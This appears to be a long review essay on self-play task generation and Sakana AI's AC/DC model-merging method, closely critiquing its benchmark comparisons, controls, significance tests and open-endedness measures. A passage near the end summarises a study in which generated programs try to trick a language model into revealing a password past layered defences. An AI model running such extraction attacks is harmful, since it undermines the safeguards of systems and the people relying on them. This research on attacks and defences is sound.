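On a long task, the solver may fail every attempt even when some attempts nearly succeed. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having the proposer carry out a task before giving it to the solver. The proposer explores a simulated environment, completes several subtasks, and saves the state of the environment after each one. The final state shows what success looks like, and the saved states allow the solver to receive partial credit.

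Suppose a task has four subtasks and four attempts complete 0, 1, 3 and 3 of them. With a pass-or-fail reward, all four attempts score 0 and the solver learns nothing. In Explorer-Zero, they score 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. On hard tasks, it is common for every attempt in a group to fail. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

Explorer-Zero's proposer earns R-Zero's difficulty reward plus bonuses for subtasks and for using different kinds of action. In AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, a solver with 30 billion weights completed 59.67% of the test tasks after self-play. The best competing self-play method reached about 52%, and reinforcement learning on tasks written by people reached 62.65%. People had spent five months creating the AppWorld data. With Explorer-Zero, nobody has to write tasks by hand, but someone must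 still build an environment whose state a program can save and compare.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) aims to combine varied tasks with reliable checks by evolving a library alongside the proposer and solver. Each entry describes a type of task and includes instructions, examples and code that checks whether a new task is valid. The program favours entries that have worked well, but also tries neglected ones and lets the proposer write some tasks without the library. It repairs entries that produce faulty tasks, removes those that are no longer useful, and adds new ones based on successful new ideas.

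A task earns R-Zero's difficulty reward if it is valid and nothing otherwise. One test of validity is whether the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's. This catches many errors, but it also rejects correct tasks on which the solver usually makes the same mistake, and those might have been worth practising. The method improved scores by up to 42.9 points on using software tools and 12.0 points on logic puzzles. The largest gains probably reflect poor initial performance, since the paper describes dramatic recoveries in models that were initially badly suited to the tasks. On logic puzzles, self-play without the library failed to produce any valid puzzles.

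Jiang and Wu's group also found that a reward based on a task's content can work better than one based on its solve rate. Their proposer wrote optimisation problems and received a higher reward when the variables and constraints depended on one another. This method required no outside problems, but people had to decide what makes an optimisation problem interesting.

### A trained pair and a merged population

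Training a proposer and a solver against each other can change their weights in any direction the training signal supports, whereas AC/DC is largely limited to mixtures of its seed models. The training can also start from one base model, without existing specialists to combine. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, but it can at least train a model directly on a task, while AC/DC can only keep a model that happens to solve it.

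The pair also ends with one solver that a person can use immediately, without having to choose among a task force's answers.

AC/DC has the advantage that its archive can keep separate specialists, even if merging them would damage both, whereas later training can overwrite a single solver's earlier abilities. Researchers can save earlier versions of a solver, as Huang and colleagues did when they identified R-Zero's best round. But these versions come from one line of training, and a solver gets no extra reward for succeeding where another fails.

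Self-play can take less than the 100 GPU hours that Dai and colleagues estimated as the minimum for reinforcement learning. A full run in the CompassPlay experiments took 71 GPU hours with Absolute Zero's reward and 95 with gradient alignment, compared with 324 for AC/DC. These hours may not be equivalent, because GPUs differ in speed. Self-play takes fewer hours for someone who needs only one model, although AC/DC still takes fewer per model.

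The two methods could be combined by using self-play to train several solvers from one base model on different kinds of tasks, then using those solvers as seeds for AC/DC.

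## What the evolved populations score on benchmarks

After each run, Dai and colleagues tested the finished task force on eight benchmarks. The task forces clearly beat much larger models that answered each question once. Most of that lead disappeared when one ordinary small model got as many attempts as the task force had members.

### The benchmarks and the baselines

| Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|
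| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects |
| MMLU Pro | a harder version of MMLU |
| GPQA | graduate-level science |
| BBH | reasoning problems that earlier models found hard |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words |
| Minerva | competition mathematics |
| HumanEval and MBPP | short Python programs |

Dai and colleagues removed the answer options from the first four benchmarks, because options make Coverage almost meaningless. If four models each pick a different answer to a four-option question, one of them must be right, even if all four chose at random. A language model first filtered out questions that make no sense without options, such as "Which of the following is true?" A judge model then compared each free answer with the correct one. Answers were limited to 256 tokens on these four benchmarks and 2,048 on the others.

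In Sakana AI's published code, the default judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is also the scientist model. The evolved models may have an advantage because the same judge helped select them.

The evolved models had 14 billion weights in Qwen3 and seven or eight billion in the other four families, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek and Llama 3. Each task force of three or eight models had several competitors:

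- the large model, an instruction-tuned model from the same family with between 67 and 235 billion weights, which answered once;
- OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also answered once;
- the three seed models, which answered once each;
- the control baseline, the family's ordinary instruction-tuned model, which answered the same question three or eight times with random sampling.

### The case for the task forces

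Dai and colleagues lead with averages over four model families, excluding Llama 3. The average Coverage of eight-model task forces was 10.19 points above the large model's score and 2.99 points above GPT-4o's. The eight-model task forces from all three Qwen generations beat GPT-4o, while DeepSeek's fell 7.7 points short. A task force of only three Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4o by about one point.

The task forces outscored the large model with fewer total weights. Three Qwen2.5 models have about 21 billion weights in total, 29% of the large model's 72 billion, and beat it by 3.85 points. Eight have about 56 billion and beat it by 9.78. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that a varied group of small models can hold as much knowledge as a single frontier model. On the project page, they also describe task forces that "can surpass GPT-4o".

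Evolution also seemed to improve on the seeds. Task forces of three covered 3.99 points more than the three seeds answering once each, although the difference ranged from −0.21 points for Qwen3 to +9.69 for DeepSeek.

### The same model asked eight times

A group of eight gets eight attempts at every question, while the large model gets one. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one right answer in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With a 30% chance per attempt, it is 94%. Coverage therefore rises with the number of answers, even when they all come from the same model.

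The table gives average Coverage on the eight benchmarks:

| Family | Large model, 1 answer | Control, 8 answers | Seeds, 8 answers in total | AC/DC, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 61.32 | 71.19 | 72.86 | 70.15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.26 | 74.43 | 75.48 | 75.04 |
| Qwen3 | 69.32 | 77.26 | 79.57 | 78.80 |
| DeepSeek | 47.68 | 53.33 | 53.63 | 60.37 |
| Llama 3 | 58.22 | 65.53 | – | 61.44 |

As a control, a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered each question eight times and scored 9.17 points above the 72-billion-parameter model. Across the four main model families, this control beat the large model by 8.16 points on average, so repeated attempts alone can produce about four fifths of the evolved populations' 10.19-point lead. The control also beat GPT-4o by 0.95 points on average.

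Compared with this control, AC/DC scored 1.04 points lower in Qwen2, but 0.61 points higher in Qwen2.5, 1.54 in Qwen3 and 7.04 in DeepSeek. The mean gain across these four families is 2.04 points, or 0.37 without DeepSeek. Including Llama 3, where AC/DC scored 4.09 points lower, the mean gain is 0.81. With groups of three, AC/DC again gained most in DeepSeek, by 9.35 points, and differed from the control by less than half a point in the Qwen families.

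The Llama 3 results also show that beating a large model that answers once means little. The Llama 3 task force lost to the control on seven of the eight benchmarks but still beat the 70-billion-weight Llama by 3.22 points.

Qwen3's gain is the most encouraging of the three Qwen results, but about two thirds of it comes from GPQA and MBPP. On the rewritten GPQA, the score rose from 13.42 to 17.45. Scores on this version move in steps of about a third of a point, which implies 298 questions, so the gain is 12 more correct answers.

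The control also takes fewer computing resources to run, because it queries one model eight times and so loads one set of weights instead of the eight that a task force of eight models needs.

Other researchers have found that varied groups gain little over groups of identical programs when both get the same number of attempts. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *More Programs or More Rolls?*, tested harnesses, the programs that arrange prompts and calls around a language model. They compared a group of eight generated harnesses and one plain single-call program with a group of nine copies of the plain program, running each program three times on 386 mathematics problems. Over 27 runs, each group answered 98.70% of the problems correctly at least once.

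The generated harnesses did differ consistently, but mostly by doing worse. On 100 problems, at least one harness lost to the plain program in all three repeats, while a harness won all three on only one problem. The problems were easy enough to leave little room for a varied group to pull ahead, and all the harnesses called the same model, so the result doesn't rule out larger benefits from models with different weights. It does suggest testing AC/DC by asking each member of a task force the same question several times and checking whether its distinctive successes recur.

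In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) evolved the prompts for a planner, an executor and a critic, all run on the same seven-billion-parameter model. The team completed 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 75.4% for a single evolved agent, a difference well within what chance could produce. Both had the same number of model calls during evolution, but the team used 1.8 times as many as the single agent on each test task.

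By contrast, *DEI* (2026) used language models to search for a varied collection of competitors and found that a mixture of models from four families did better than copies of one model given the same total number of calls. The mixture filled 28% more of the possible niches than a single model, while a group of identical models filled no more than the single model did. Models from separate families probably differ more than AC/DC's offspring, which share a base model and usually the same three ancestors.

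### Asking the seeds eight times

The control uses only the general model, although an AC/DC run also starts with specialists. Dai and colleagues also took eight answers from the seed models: three from the general model, three from the coding specialist and two from the mathematics specialist. These answers beat AC/DC by 2.71 points for Qwen2, 0.44 for Qwen2.5 and 0.77 for Qwen3, but lost by 6.74 for DeepSeek.

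The Qwen3 seeds' lead over AC/DC depends on their unusually high score of 95.40 on MBPP, where no other Qwen3 group scored above 86.00. Without MBPP, AC/DC leads by 77.77 to 77.30.

Dai and colleagues reply that the 3-3-2 split is arbitrary and that other splits would give different results. They chose it partly because the coding models did better than the mathematics models across the benchmarks, so this baseline used some information that AC/DC never had. They also object that the baseline gets its score by repeatedly sampling a few existing models, whereas their method discovers new ones. Choosing dozens of specialists by hand would be impractical.

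These are reasonable arguments for AC/DC as a way of producing many models, but they are a weaker defence of its scores, because AC/DC and the baseline each gave eight answers and the baseline needed no evolution. If an arbitrary split can beat AC/DC in three model families, a carefully chosen one might beat it by more. Dai and colleagues say that AC/DC consistently beats the control in every family, but their Qwen2 figures contradict this.

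The strongest evidence for AC/DC comes from the four rewritten benchmarks, where its advantage is more consistent than in the overall averages. AC/DC beat the eight seed answers on all four in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, though the margins in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were small, from 0.06 to 2.68 points. The Qwen2 task force won only on GPQA and lost by about five or six points on each of the other three.

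### Why DeepSeek is different

DeepSeek's general model was poor at mathematics and coding, and its specialists were much better. When asked each question eight times, the general model covered 34.94% of Minerva and 59.20% of MBPP, while the AC/DC task force covered 64.00% and 76.60%. These two benchmarks account for more than four fifths of the task force's lead over the control.

That lead partly reflects skills the control lacked. The three DeepSeek seeds covered 49.48% of Minerva with one answer each, while the general model covered 22.90% in three attempts. Specialists had less to add in the Qwen families, where the general model's eight attempts already covered between 77% and 95% of Minerva, slightly more than AC/DC's in every case.

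AC/DC also beat eight answers from the DeepSeek seeds, which access to specialists doesn't explain. The largest gains were outside programming, with 13.66 points on BBH, 12.44 on GSM8K and 10.39 on MMLU Pro. This is probably because the coding seed was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow requests, so its answers to non-coding questions were often of little use. Merging could combine its coding skill with the general model's ability to understand a question and answer in the right form.

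The DeepSeek results are the best evidence in the evaluation that a merged population can do more than its seeds can separately. They suggest that AC/DC helps most when the specialists have skills the general model lacks and can still be merged with it. But with only one model family, it is hard to rule out a lucky run.

### Three seed tasks or four

The four hand-chosen tasks that start a run can matter more than the gap between AC/DC and the control. Dai and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 runs that started from all four with one that left out the Python task. These are the scores for eight models on the rewritten benchmarks, with the control added:

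| Benchmark | Three seed tasks | Four seed tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.31 | 67.80 | 69.35 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.63 | 66.30 | 67.95 |
| GPQA | 11.41 | 7.72 | 12.42 |
| BBH | 90.29 | 88.40 | 89.29 |

AC/DC beats the control in three of the four comparisons when it starts from three seed tasks, but loses all four when it starts from four seed tasks. The three-task run averaged 69.31 over seven benchmarks, excluding MBPP, while the four-task runs averaged 67.93. However, adding the Python task raised the HumanEval score from 90.24 to 93.29.

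The main Qwen2.5 results use the better setting, so the 0.61-point lead over the control is a favourable case for this family. The same method with all four seed tasks might well have produced no lead. The four-task scores average two runs, so some of the difference between the settings may be ordinary variation between runs, although 5.5 points on MMLU is a lot to attribute to that.

### Comparison with other merging methods

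Dai and colleagues also compared AC/DC with CycleQD and with plain dominated novelty search on fixed tasks. All three methods started from the Qwen2 seeds. The two comparison methods used 200 training questions as tasks, 50 each from GSM8K, MBPP and two agent benchmarks about operating systems and databases.

| Method | 3 models, all benchmarks | 3 models, without Minerva | 8 models, all benchmarks | 8 models, without Minerva |
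|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC/DC | 58.21 | 60.82 | 66.86 | 69.00 |
| Dominated novelty search | 58.39 | 60.18 | 64.97 | 66.48 |
| CycleQD | 58.13 | 59.85 | 63.68 | 65.42 |

The paper's main text reports only averages that exclude Minerva. Dai and colleagues explain that limited computing power forced them to use a shorter answer limit on that benchmark, which hides what the models can do. Leaving it out favours AC/DC. With three models, AC/DC loses to dominated novelty search by 0.18 points when Minerva is included, but wins by 0.64 points when it is excluded.

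With eight models, AC/DC leads dominated novelty search by 1.89 points when Minerva is included and 2.52 when it is not, and it leads CycleQD by more than three points in both cases. It also did better on GSM8K and MBPP, although the other two methods had training questions from those benchmarks and AC/DC had at most a single seed task. This supports the idea that varied synthetic tasks are a better basis for evolution than a small sample from a few benchmarks.

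The comparison doesn't show that coevolution caused the improvement, because AC/DC also had around 1,000 tasks instead of 200 and chose its task force by searching for the highest combined Coverage. Dai and colleagues took the eight models with the highest selection scores for dominated novelty search, and the best two from each of four archives for CycleQD. Neither rule directly selects models that complement one another.

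Repeated sampling also does about as well as AC/DC here, and better than both earlier methods. In a test with similarly short answer limits, the ordinary Qwen2 model asked eight times scored 66.71 with Minerva included and 69.66 without it.

### Choosing one answer

A user normally needs one answer, so Dai and colleagues also tested Best-of-N selection, which picks one of N candidate answers without access to the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, with the options restored, a judge model compared answers in pairs until one was left. For mathematics, the judge chose from all the answers at once. For code, they used the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers).

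The four mathematics and coding benchmarks have the same form in both tests, so they show how much the selection step loses. These are averages over those four for Qwen2.5:

| Group | At least one answer correct | Chosen answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AC/DC, 8 models | 88.9 | 79.5 |
| Control, 8 answers | 89.1 | 82.1 |
| 72-billion-weight model, 1 answer | 85.9 | 85.9 |

AC/DC goes from three points above the large model to more than six below it. The control also falls behind, but by less. One possible reason is that eight samples from one good model include more correct answers to choose from, whereas when only one specialist can solve a question, the judge has to pick out one right answer among eight.

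Across all eight benchmarks, AC/DC's gains over the control with eight answers were +0.34 in Qwen2, −0.83 in Qwen2.5, +0.50 in Qwen3 and +7.92 in DeepSeek. The three Qwen results average about zero. All four families together average 1.98, but the paper's summary table, which lists only these four, gives an average gain of 1.05. That figure matches the individual scores only if Llama 3's loss of 2.68 is included.

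GPT-4o beat every task force in this test, by 7.17 points on average. The Qwen3 task force came closest, 1.02 points behind. The task forces of eight scored lower than the large models from their own families in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but higher in Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

The Qwen3 win is doubtful because some of the large model's scores are implausible. It got 8.48% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Many of its answers were probably cut off or in a form the marking program couldn't read. Better handling of those answers could easily reverse the task force's overall lead of 1.37 points.

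Selection also uses some of the compute that small models are meant to save. In Sakana AI's published set-up, the judge runs on the same server as the scientist model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. That model scored 84.65% on standard MMLU when answering the questions itself, while choosing among the eight Qwen2.5 models' answers gave 79.41%. Until there is a more reliable way to choose that takes less compute, a user who can run the judge would often do better to ask it directly.

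### What the significance tests cover

Dai and colleagues report that AC/DC's Coverage is significantly higher than the control's with eight answers (p = 0.0175). If AC/DC had no real advantage, a result at least this favourable would be expected less than 2% of the time, under the test's assumptions.

For each benchmark, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They then took the 32 differences between AC/DC and the control, one for each of eight benchmarks in each of four families, and drew 50,000 random samples from these differences. Nearly all the samples had a positive average.

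The rescaling makes a point count much more on some benchmarks than on others. GPQA scores ranged from 0 to about 17, and Minerva scores from about 23 to 95. A four-point gain on GPQA therefore counts roughly four times as much as the same gain on Minerva. GPQA is also one of the benchmarks whose scores vary most between runs.

More seriously, the test treats the 32 differences as independent. They come from only four families, and the eight DeepSeek differences all depend on the same evolved population. If each family counts as one observation, the average gain is 2.04 points with a standard error of about 1.75, which is not significant. Including Llama 3, which is missing from the test, would weaken the result further.

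Like the tests on AC/DC's separate parts, this test cannot show how much the result would vary between runs. When Dai and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 runs, the benchmark scores with eight answers had an average standard deviation of 1.80 points for AC/DC (two runs) and 0.59 for the control (three runs). Much of AC/DC's variation came from Minerva, where the two runs differed by about seven points. This much variation makes the half-point and one-point differences in the Qwen families hard to interpret.

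Some of AC/DC's other advantages are not significant at the usual 0.05 level, including those over eight answers from the seeds (p = 0.13) and over the control on the three rewritten knowledge benchmarks (p = 0.26). Its advantage over the large models is highly significant, but its many extra attempts would be expected to produce an advantage.

### Replications and newer models

There appears to be no published replication or larger run of AC/DC between April and December 2026. *Sakana Fugu* describes a later Sakana AI product, a language model that decides when to delegate work to other models and how to combine their answers. It builds on two other research projects, Trinity and the Conductor, which coordinate models instead of breeding them as AC/DC does.

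The models in the AC/DC evaluation are also well behind the frontier of late 2026. GPT-4o was already no longer a leading model when the paper was submitted to the conference. Sakana AI's *Trinity*, which describes a paper submitted to the same conference, names GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet as the top models at that time.

Nobody has shown whether AC/DC would help stronger models more or less. Its gain over the control rose from −1.04 with Qwen2 to +0.61 with Qwen2.5 and +1.54 with Qwen3. This could be a trend, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the Qwen3 models were also twice as large as the others. Testing this on current models would require harder benchmarks, because eight attempts by the ordinary Qwen3 model already cover more than 90% of the questions on four of the eight benchmarks used here.

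## Whether a run keeps producing new things

Open-endedness concerns whether a run was still producing new things when it stopped. Benchmark scores don't measure this, because they describe only the models the run ends with. New weights aren't enough evidence either, since every merge creates weights that no earlier model had, even if the new model does nothing new. Researchers have devised several measures that try to distinguish real novelty from change.

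### An observer's predictions

The two conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness, novelty and learnability, both concern an observer's prediction errors. To test an AC/DC run for them, an observer could study the early models and predict which tasks later ones will solve. The errors might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Generations seen | Error for generation 20 | Error for generation 30 | Error for generation 40 |
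|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 20 | – | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30 | – | – | 0.20 |

The errors grow from left to right because later generations are less familiar, and they shrink from top to bottom because the observer is learning. If the run had stalled at generation 20, every entry in the top row would be 0.30.

Hughes and colleagues suggest three kinds of observer: people, a language model acting as judge, or a prediction program that learns during the run. In each case, someone must set the measure of error without knowing anything about the system. They also suggest a looser version of learnability, in which errors only have to be unlikely to rise.

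A system can pass this test and still have large gaps in its abilities. Go programs that train against themselves kept producing strategies that experts found surprising and learned from, but researchers later beat such programs with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Dai and colleagues cite this definition when they explain why AC/DC adjusts the difficulty of its tasks, but they use other measures to track innovation.

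### Survival compared with chance

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics for artificial life. A researcher counts the time steps in which each component of a system, such as a type of organism, is present. A high count may mean that the component is useful, or only that it was lucky. To tell the difference, the researcher also does a neutral run with the same numbers of births and deaths, in which chance alone decides what survives. The researcher sets a threshold at a count that is rare in the neutral run, and tracks how often new components cross it in the real run.

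Suppose new models take four of AC/DC's 16 places in every generation. In a neutral run, where survival is random, each model has a 12 in 16 chance of surviving a generation, so its chance of surviving ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A model that lasts much longer probably has a trait that selection favours. If new models keep arriving but none lasts that long, the run is changing without producing lasting innovations.

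The MODES measures, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, deal with luck in a different way. They ignore anything that leaves no descendants after a set period, and then measure four properties of what remains:

- change: how many components were absent at the previous check;
- novelty: how many have never appeared before;
- complexity: how complex the most complex component is;
- ecology: how many kinds coexist, and how evenly.

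Measuring change and novelty separately shows when populations are cycling through old strategies. For example, two populations that repeatedly cycle through rock, paper and scissors keep changing but produce nothing new after the first cycle.

Applying either method to AC/DC requires deciding what counts as a component. Nearly every model has unique weights and probably a unique skill vector, so if whole models were the components, almost every one would count as new. A more useful component might be a type of task that no earlier model could solve.

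### Challenges created and solved

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, introduced a measure that covers both sides of a coevolving system. They start from the idea that if existing agents can already solve every new challenge, the system has created nothing meaningfully new. Their measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. An environment adds one to the total if it meets two conditions:

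- when created, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent from the whole run so far;
- some agent in the run eventually solves it.

*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes the total as the amount of interesting new content an algorithm generates. The total can never fall, so the important questions are whether it keeps rising and how fast.

Enhanced POET also judges whether two environments differ meaningfully. It ranks all the agents by how well they do in each environment and compares the rankings. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps. A course that reorders the agents this way probably poses a new kind of problem, whatever it looks like.

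AC/DC's tasks would score poorly on a strict version of this count, because the program accepts a task only if at least one current model already solves it. A looser version could count tasks that few earlier models solve but many later ones do.

### The Vendi score

Dai and colleagues measure the diversity of their tasks with the Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022. It can be read as the effective number of different items in a collection. For n items, K is an n-by-n table of their similarities, from 0 for wholly distinct to 1 for identical. The score is

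VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Here the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they act like shares, each belonging to a separate direction in which the items vary. An eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum.

If all n items are identical, every entry in K is 1. One eigenvalue of K/n is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is exp(0) = 1. If the items are completely distinct, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All n eigenvalues of K/n are then 1/n, so the score is exp(ln n) = n. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

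Adding more items doesn't necessarily raise the score. Two distinct tasks score 2, but one task and nine copies of another score only 1.38.

The result depends on how the program measures similarity. AC/DC compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that texts with a similar structure can have very different meanings. The program could also make the opposite error and treat the same reasoning problem as two different ones because it appears in two very different stories.

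### New tasks in AC/DC

Dai and colleagues tracked the tasks in a run where the program could request only harder or novel ones. The Vendi score of all the accepted tasks rose throughout, but it rose less per revision later in the run than in the early generations. For most of the run, the program requested mainly harder tasks. It began to shift toward novel ones around generation 35, and at generation 45 the run added 23 harder tasks and 48 novel ones.

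Dai and colleagues interpret this as continuing innovation. They think the models had reached the limit of their abilities at that point, so the program switched from making tasks harder to exploring new kinds of task. The number of new tasks, 71, was similar to that in earlier generations. They attribute the slower growth in the Vendi score partly to the weakness of embeddings, and give more weight to the judge model that compares each new task with its nearest neighbours.

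These figures also fit a run that is starting to stall. "Harder" and "novel" are instructions the program gives the scientist model. The program asks for a harder task when most of the models pass the parent task. With requests for easier tasks switched off, it presumably asks for a novel task when most models fail the parent. If so, the shift at generation 45 shows that the models were passing fewer of the tasks, which could mean they had stopped keeping up.

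The steady total is weaker evidence than it looks. The program requests a set number of tasks at each revision, so a steady total shows that the filters accepted a similar share each time. This does rule out a scientist model that can only repeat itself, if the judge model can recognise repetition.

Random sampling from a fixed supply would also make the Vendi score grow more slowly over time. If someone draws balls from a bag that contains 100 colours in equal numbers, putting each ball back, the effective number of colours drawn rises quickly at first, then more slowly as repeats become common, and levels off near 100. The scientist model could produce a similar curve by writing tasks from a fixed repertoire, even if the evolving models had no influence on them. A useful control would have the scientist model write the same number of tasks without any information about pass rates.

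Hughes and colleagues give a reason to expect such a limit. They argue that a language model trained on fixed data can't surprise an observer forever if the observer can learn that data. However, they add that new material in the prompt might let a model keep recombining ideas if something outside the model checks the results. AC/DC does supply new material, because each prompt contains a parent task and three other tasks from the current pool. Ten or so revisions are too few to show whether this is enough.

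### New models in AC/DC

New models also entered AC/DC's archive throughout the run. When Dai and colleagues instead ran dominated novelty search on 200 fixed benchmark questions, the number of new models entering the archive dropped early on. They conclude that changing the tasks keeps the search for models going.

But changing the tasks can cause turnover even if the models never improve. Suppose that every model's score is a random draw from the same range, and that the program keeps the top 16. After g generations, 16 + 8g models have competed on the same tasks, and each is equally likely to be in the top 16. The expected number of successful newcomers among the eight children in generation g is therefore

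8 × 16 ÷ (16 + 8g) = 16 ÷ (g + 2).

This gives about five newcomers in generation 1, two in generation 5, and one every three generations by generation 50. If a new set of tasks instead gives every model a fresh random score, the eight children compete on equal terms with the 16 existing models, and about five get in, however late in the run. The number of newcomers would therefore fall with fixed tasks and stay steady with changing tasks, even though there is no progress in either case.

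The effect in AC/DC must be weaker than this, because the program changes only part of the pool at a time. At generation 45, the 71 new tasks made up about 28% of the 250 active ones. Even so, they could change the order of closely matched models. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving any task, and their results are independent, 71 new tasks will typically change the gap between their overall scores by about 2.3 percentage points. The fitness scores of the whole Qwen2 task force spanned only nine points. Related models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the real shifts are probably smaller.

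In Enhanced POET, a change in the ranking is a sign that a new environment is interesting. A change can mean the same in AC/DC if the new order reflects different skills, but luck and marking errors also change the order. A neutral control could separate these causes by revising the tasks on the normal schedule while making every child model directly from the three seed models. Improvements couldn't build up from one generation to the next, so any steady turnover would come from the changing tasks. The comparison with fixed benchmark questions can't separate them, because those tasks also differed from AC/DC's in number and origin.

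Benchmark performance is better evidence of progress, since the questions stay the same. Dai and colleagues report that the average score on MMLU and MMLU Pro kept rising up to generation 50, which reshuffled rankings can't explain. However, the models may just be answering familiar kinds of question more reliably, so the rise is better evidence of improvement than of novelty. A task force chosen late in the run also has an advantage because it is selected from a larger archive.

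### The comparison with static tasks

Dai and colleagues also tried to measure how much the changing tasks contribute. They compared the finished Qwen2.5 task forces with one from generation 5, when the run was still using its first set of tasks. These are the Coverage scores:

| Benchmarks | 3 models, generation 5 | 3 models, end of run | 8 models, generation 5 | 8 models, end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
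| MMLU | 53.15 | 56.67 | 59.38 | 67.80 |
| Minerva | 51.48 | 40.69 | 59.62 | 56.33 |
| Average of seven | 60.16 | 60.27 | 64.31 | 67.93 |
| Average without Minerva | 61.60 | 63.54 | 65.09 | 69.86 |

The gain on all seven benchmarks was 0.11 points with three models and 3.62 with eight. The end-of-run scores are averages of two runs. Dai and colleagues treat the generation-5 result as an estimate of what a full run on static tasks would achieve, and conclude that coevolution is critical for finding varied and complementary skills.

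The estimate depends on the models making no further progress on the first set of tasks after generation 5. Dai and colleagues consider this reasonable because new models became rare in the run on fixed benchmark questions. But even a few new models can be better than the ones they replace.

The earlier task force also had several disadvantages unrelated to static tasks. By generation 5, the program had made 40 children, compared with 400 by the end. If it had about 16 models to choose from, there were about 13,000 possible groups of eight, compared with roughly 29 billion for the final archive of about 80 models. There were also fewer tasks at that point for judging which models complement one another.

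A larger choice of models could explain why groups of eight gained so much more than groups of three. If coevolution had mainly produced better individual models, the groups of three should also have shown a clear gain. Better models probably account for part of the improvement, because the groups of three gained 1.94 points when Minerva is left out.

The drop on Minerva may reflect a change in the tasks. Dai and colleagues suggest that the early pool contained a lot of mathematics and that later revisions made it more varied. If so, the evolving tasks did influence which skills survived, and the models lost some mathematical ability in exchange for broader knowledge.

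The comparison is good evidence that runs continue to improve after generation 5. With eight models, the gain on MMLU was 8.42 points, while the standard deviation between the two full runs on that benchmark was about 1.5. Testing whether the changing tasks caused the improvement would require running all 50 generations on the first set of tasks and choosing from an archive of similar size. Another run could use all 1,000 or so tasks from the start, which would show whether the improvement depends on changing the tasks or only on having more of them. Each control should take no more than a few hundred GPU hours.

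### Enhanced POET's longer runs

Fifty generations are also too few to show whether innovation will last. Wang and colleagues ran Enhanced POET for 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, and repeated the run five times. Its ANNECS total and that of the original POET rose at a similar rate at first, so a short run would not have shown which system would keep innovating. After about 20,000 iterations, the original levelled off, while Enhanced POET kept adding courses almost as fast as before.

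The original POET stopped producing new things because a few numbers described all its stumps, gaps and slopes. Enhanced POET uses small evolving neural networks to generate the ground, and these can in principle produce a landscape of any shape. The comparison supports the view that many runs end because the supply of possible tasks is limited. But the two systems also differed in how they measured novelty and moved walkers between courses, so the richer landscapes may not fully explain the improvement.

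Even Enhanced POET slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the courses had become harder, so each walker needed more training before the program could make new courses from that walker's course. They expect the total to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses.

They also repeated a test from the original POET to see whether walkers could solve a run's courses without first training on the other courses it had created. They chose courses that the runs had solved early, in the middle and late, and trained new walkers directly on each with as much computation as POET had used. Direct training solved many of the early courses but did much worse on the middle and late ones, so the later courses were harder as well as different. AC/DC's final evaluation, in which all the archived models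 attempt all the accepted tasks, could support a similar check. If the run made real progress, early models should fail many late tasks that later models solve.

### Programs that compete with one another

Two other systems use language models to write competing programs. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested several ways of doing this in Car Tag, a game where a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile evader. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side. One version kept only the latest program for each side, another used novelty search, and a third used quality-diversity. In an open-loop control, GPT-4o wrote new programs without being given any results.

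The quality-diversity version had the best combined score for quality and variety. Its programs used methods from many parts of computer science, including tree search and techniques for predicting an opponent's position. But the open-loop control also produced strong pursuers, probably because textbooks and public code already contain many good solutions. In AC/DC, the scientist model may likewise supply variety that doesn't depend on coevolution.

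The open-loop control did much worse in a second game, Gandalf, in which programs try to trick a language model into revealing a password. The game has seven levels of defence, and the quality-diversity version's median win rate was between 70% and 100% on each of the first six. The open-loop version's was 15% on levels three and four and zero from level five onwards. Feedback helped the search find things that the language model did not produce without it.

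No version beat level seven, which combines the defences of levels three to six. An attack on this level has to disguise both the request and the answer. Dharna and colleagues explain that the language model gets only a few earlier programs at a time, that these rarely contain all the necessary pieces, and that the model must then combine the pieces without breaking any.

The system also wrote new defences, and within ten iterations these stopped all 18 of the attackers chosen for the test. Even the open-loop version did this. Because the attackers were fixed, the result doesn't show whether a continuing contest would have produced new attacks. The Car Tag scores describe the finished collections, so they don't show whether new strategies were still appearing at the end.

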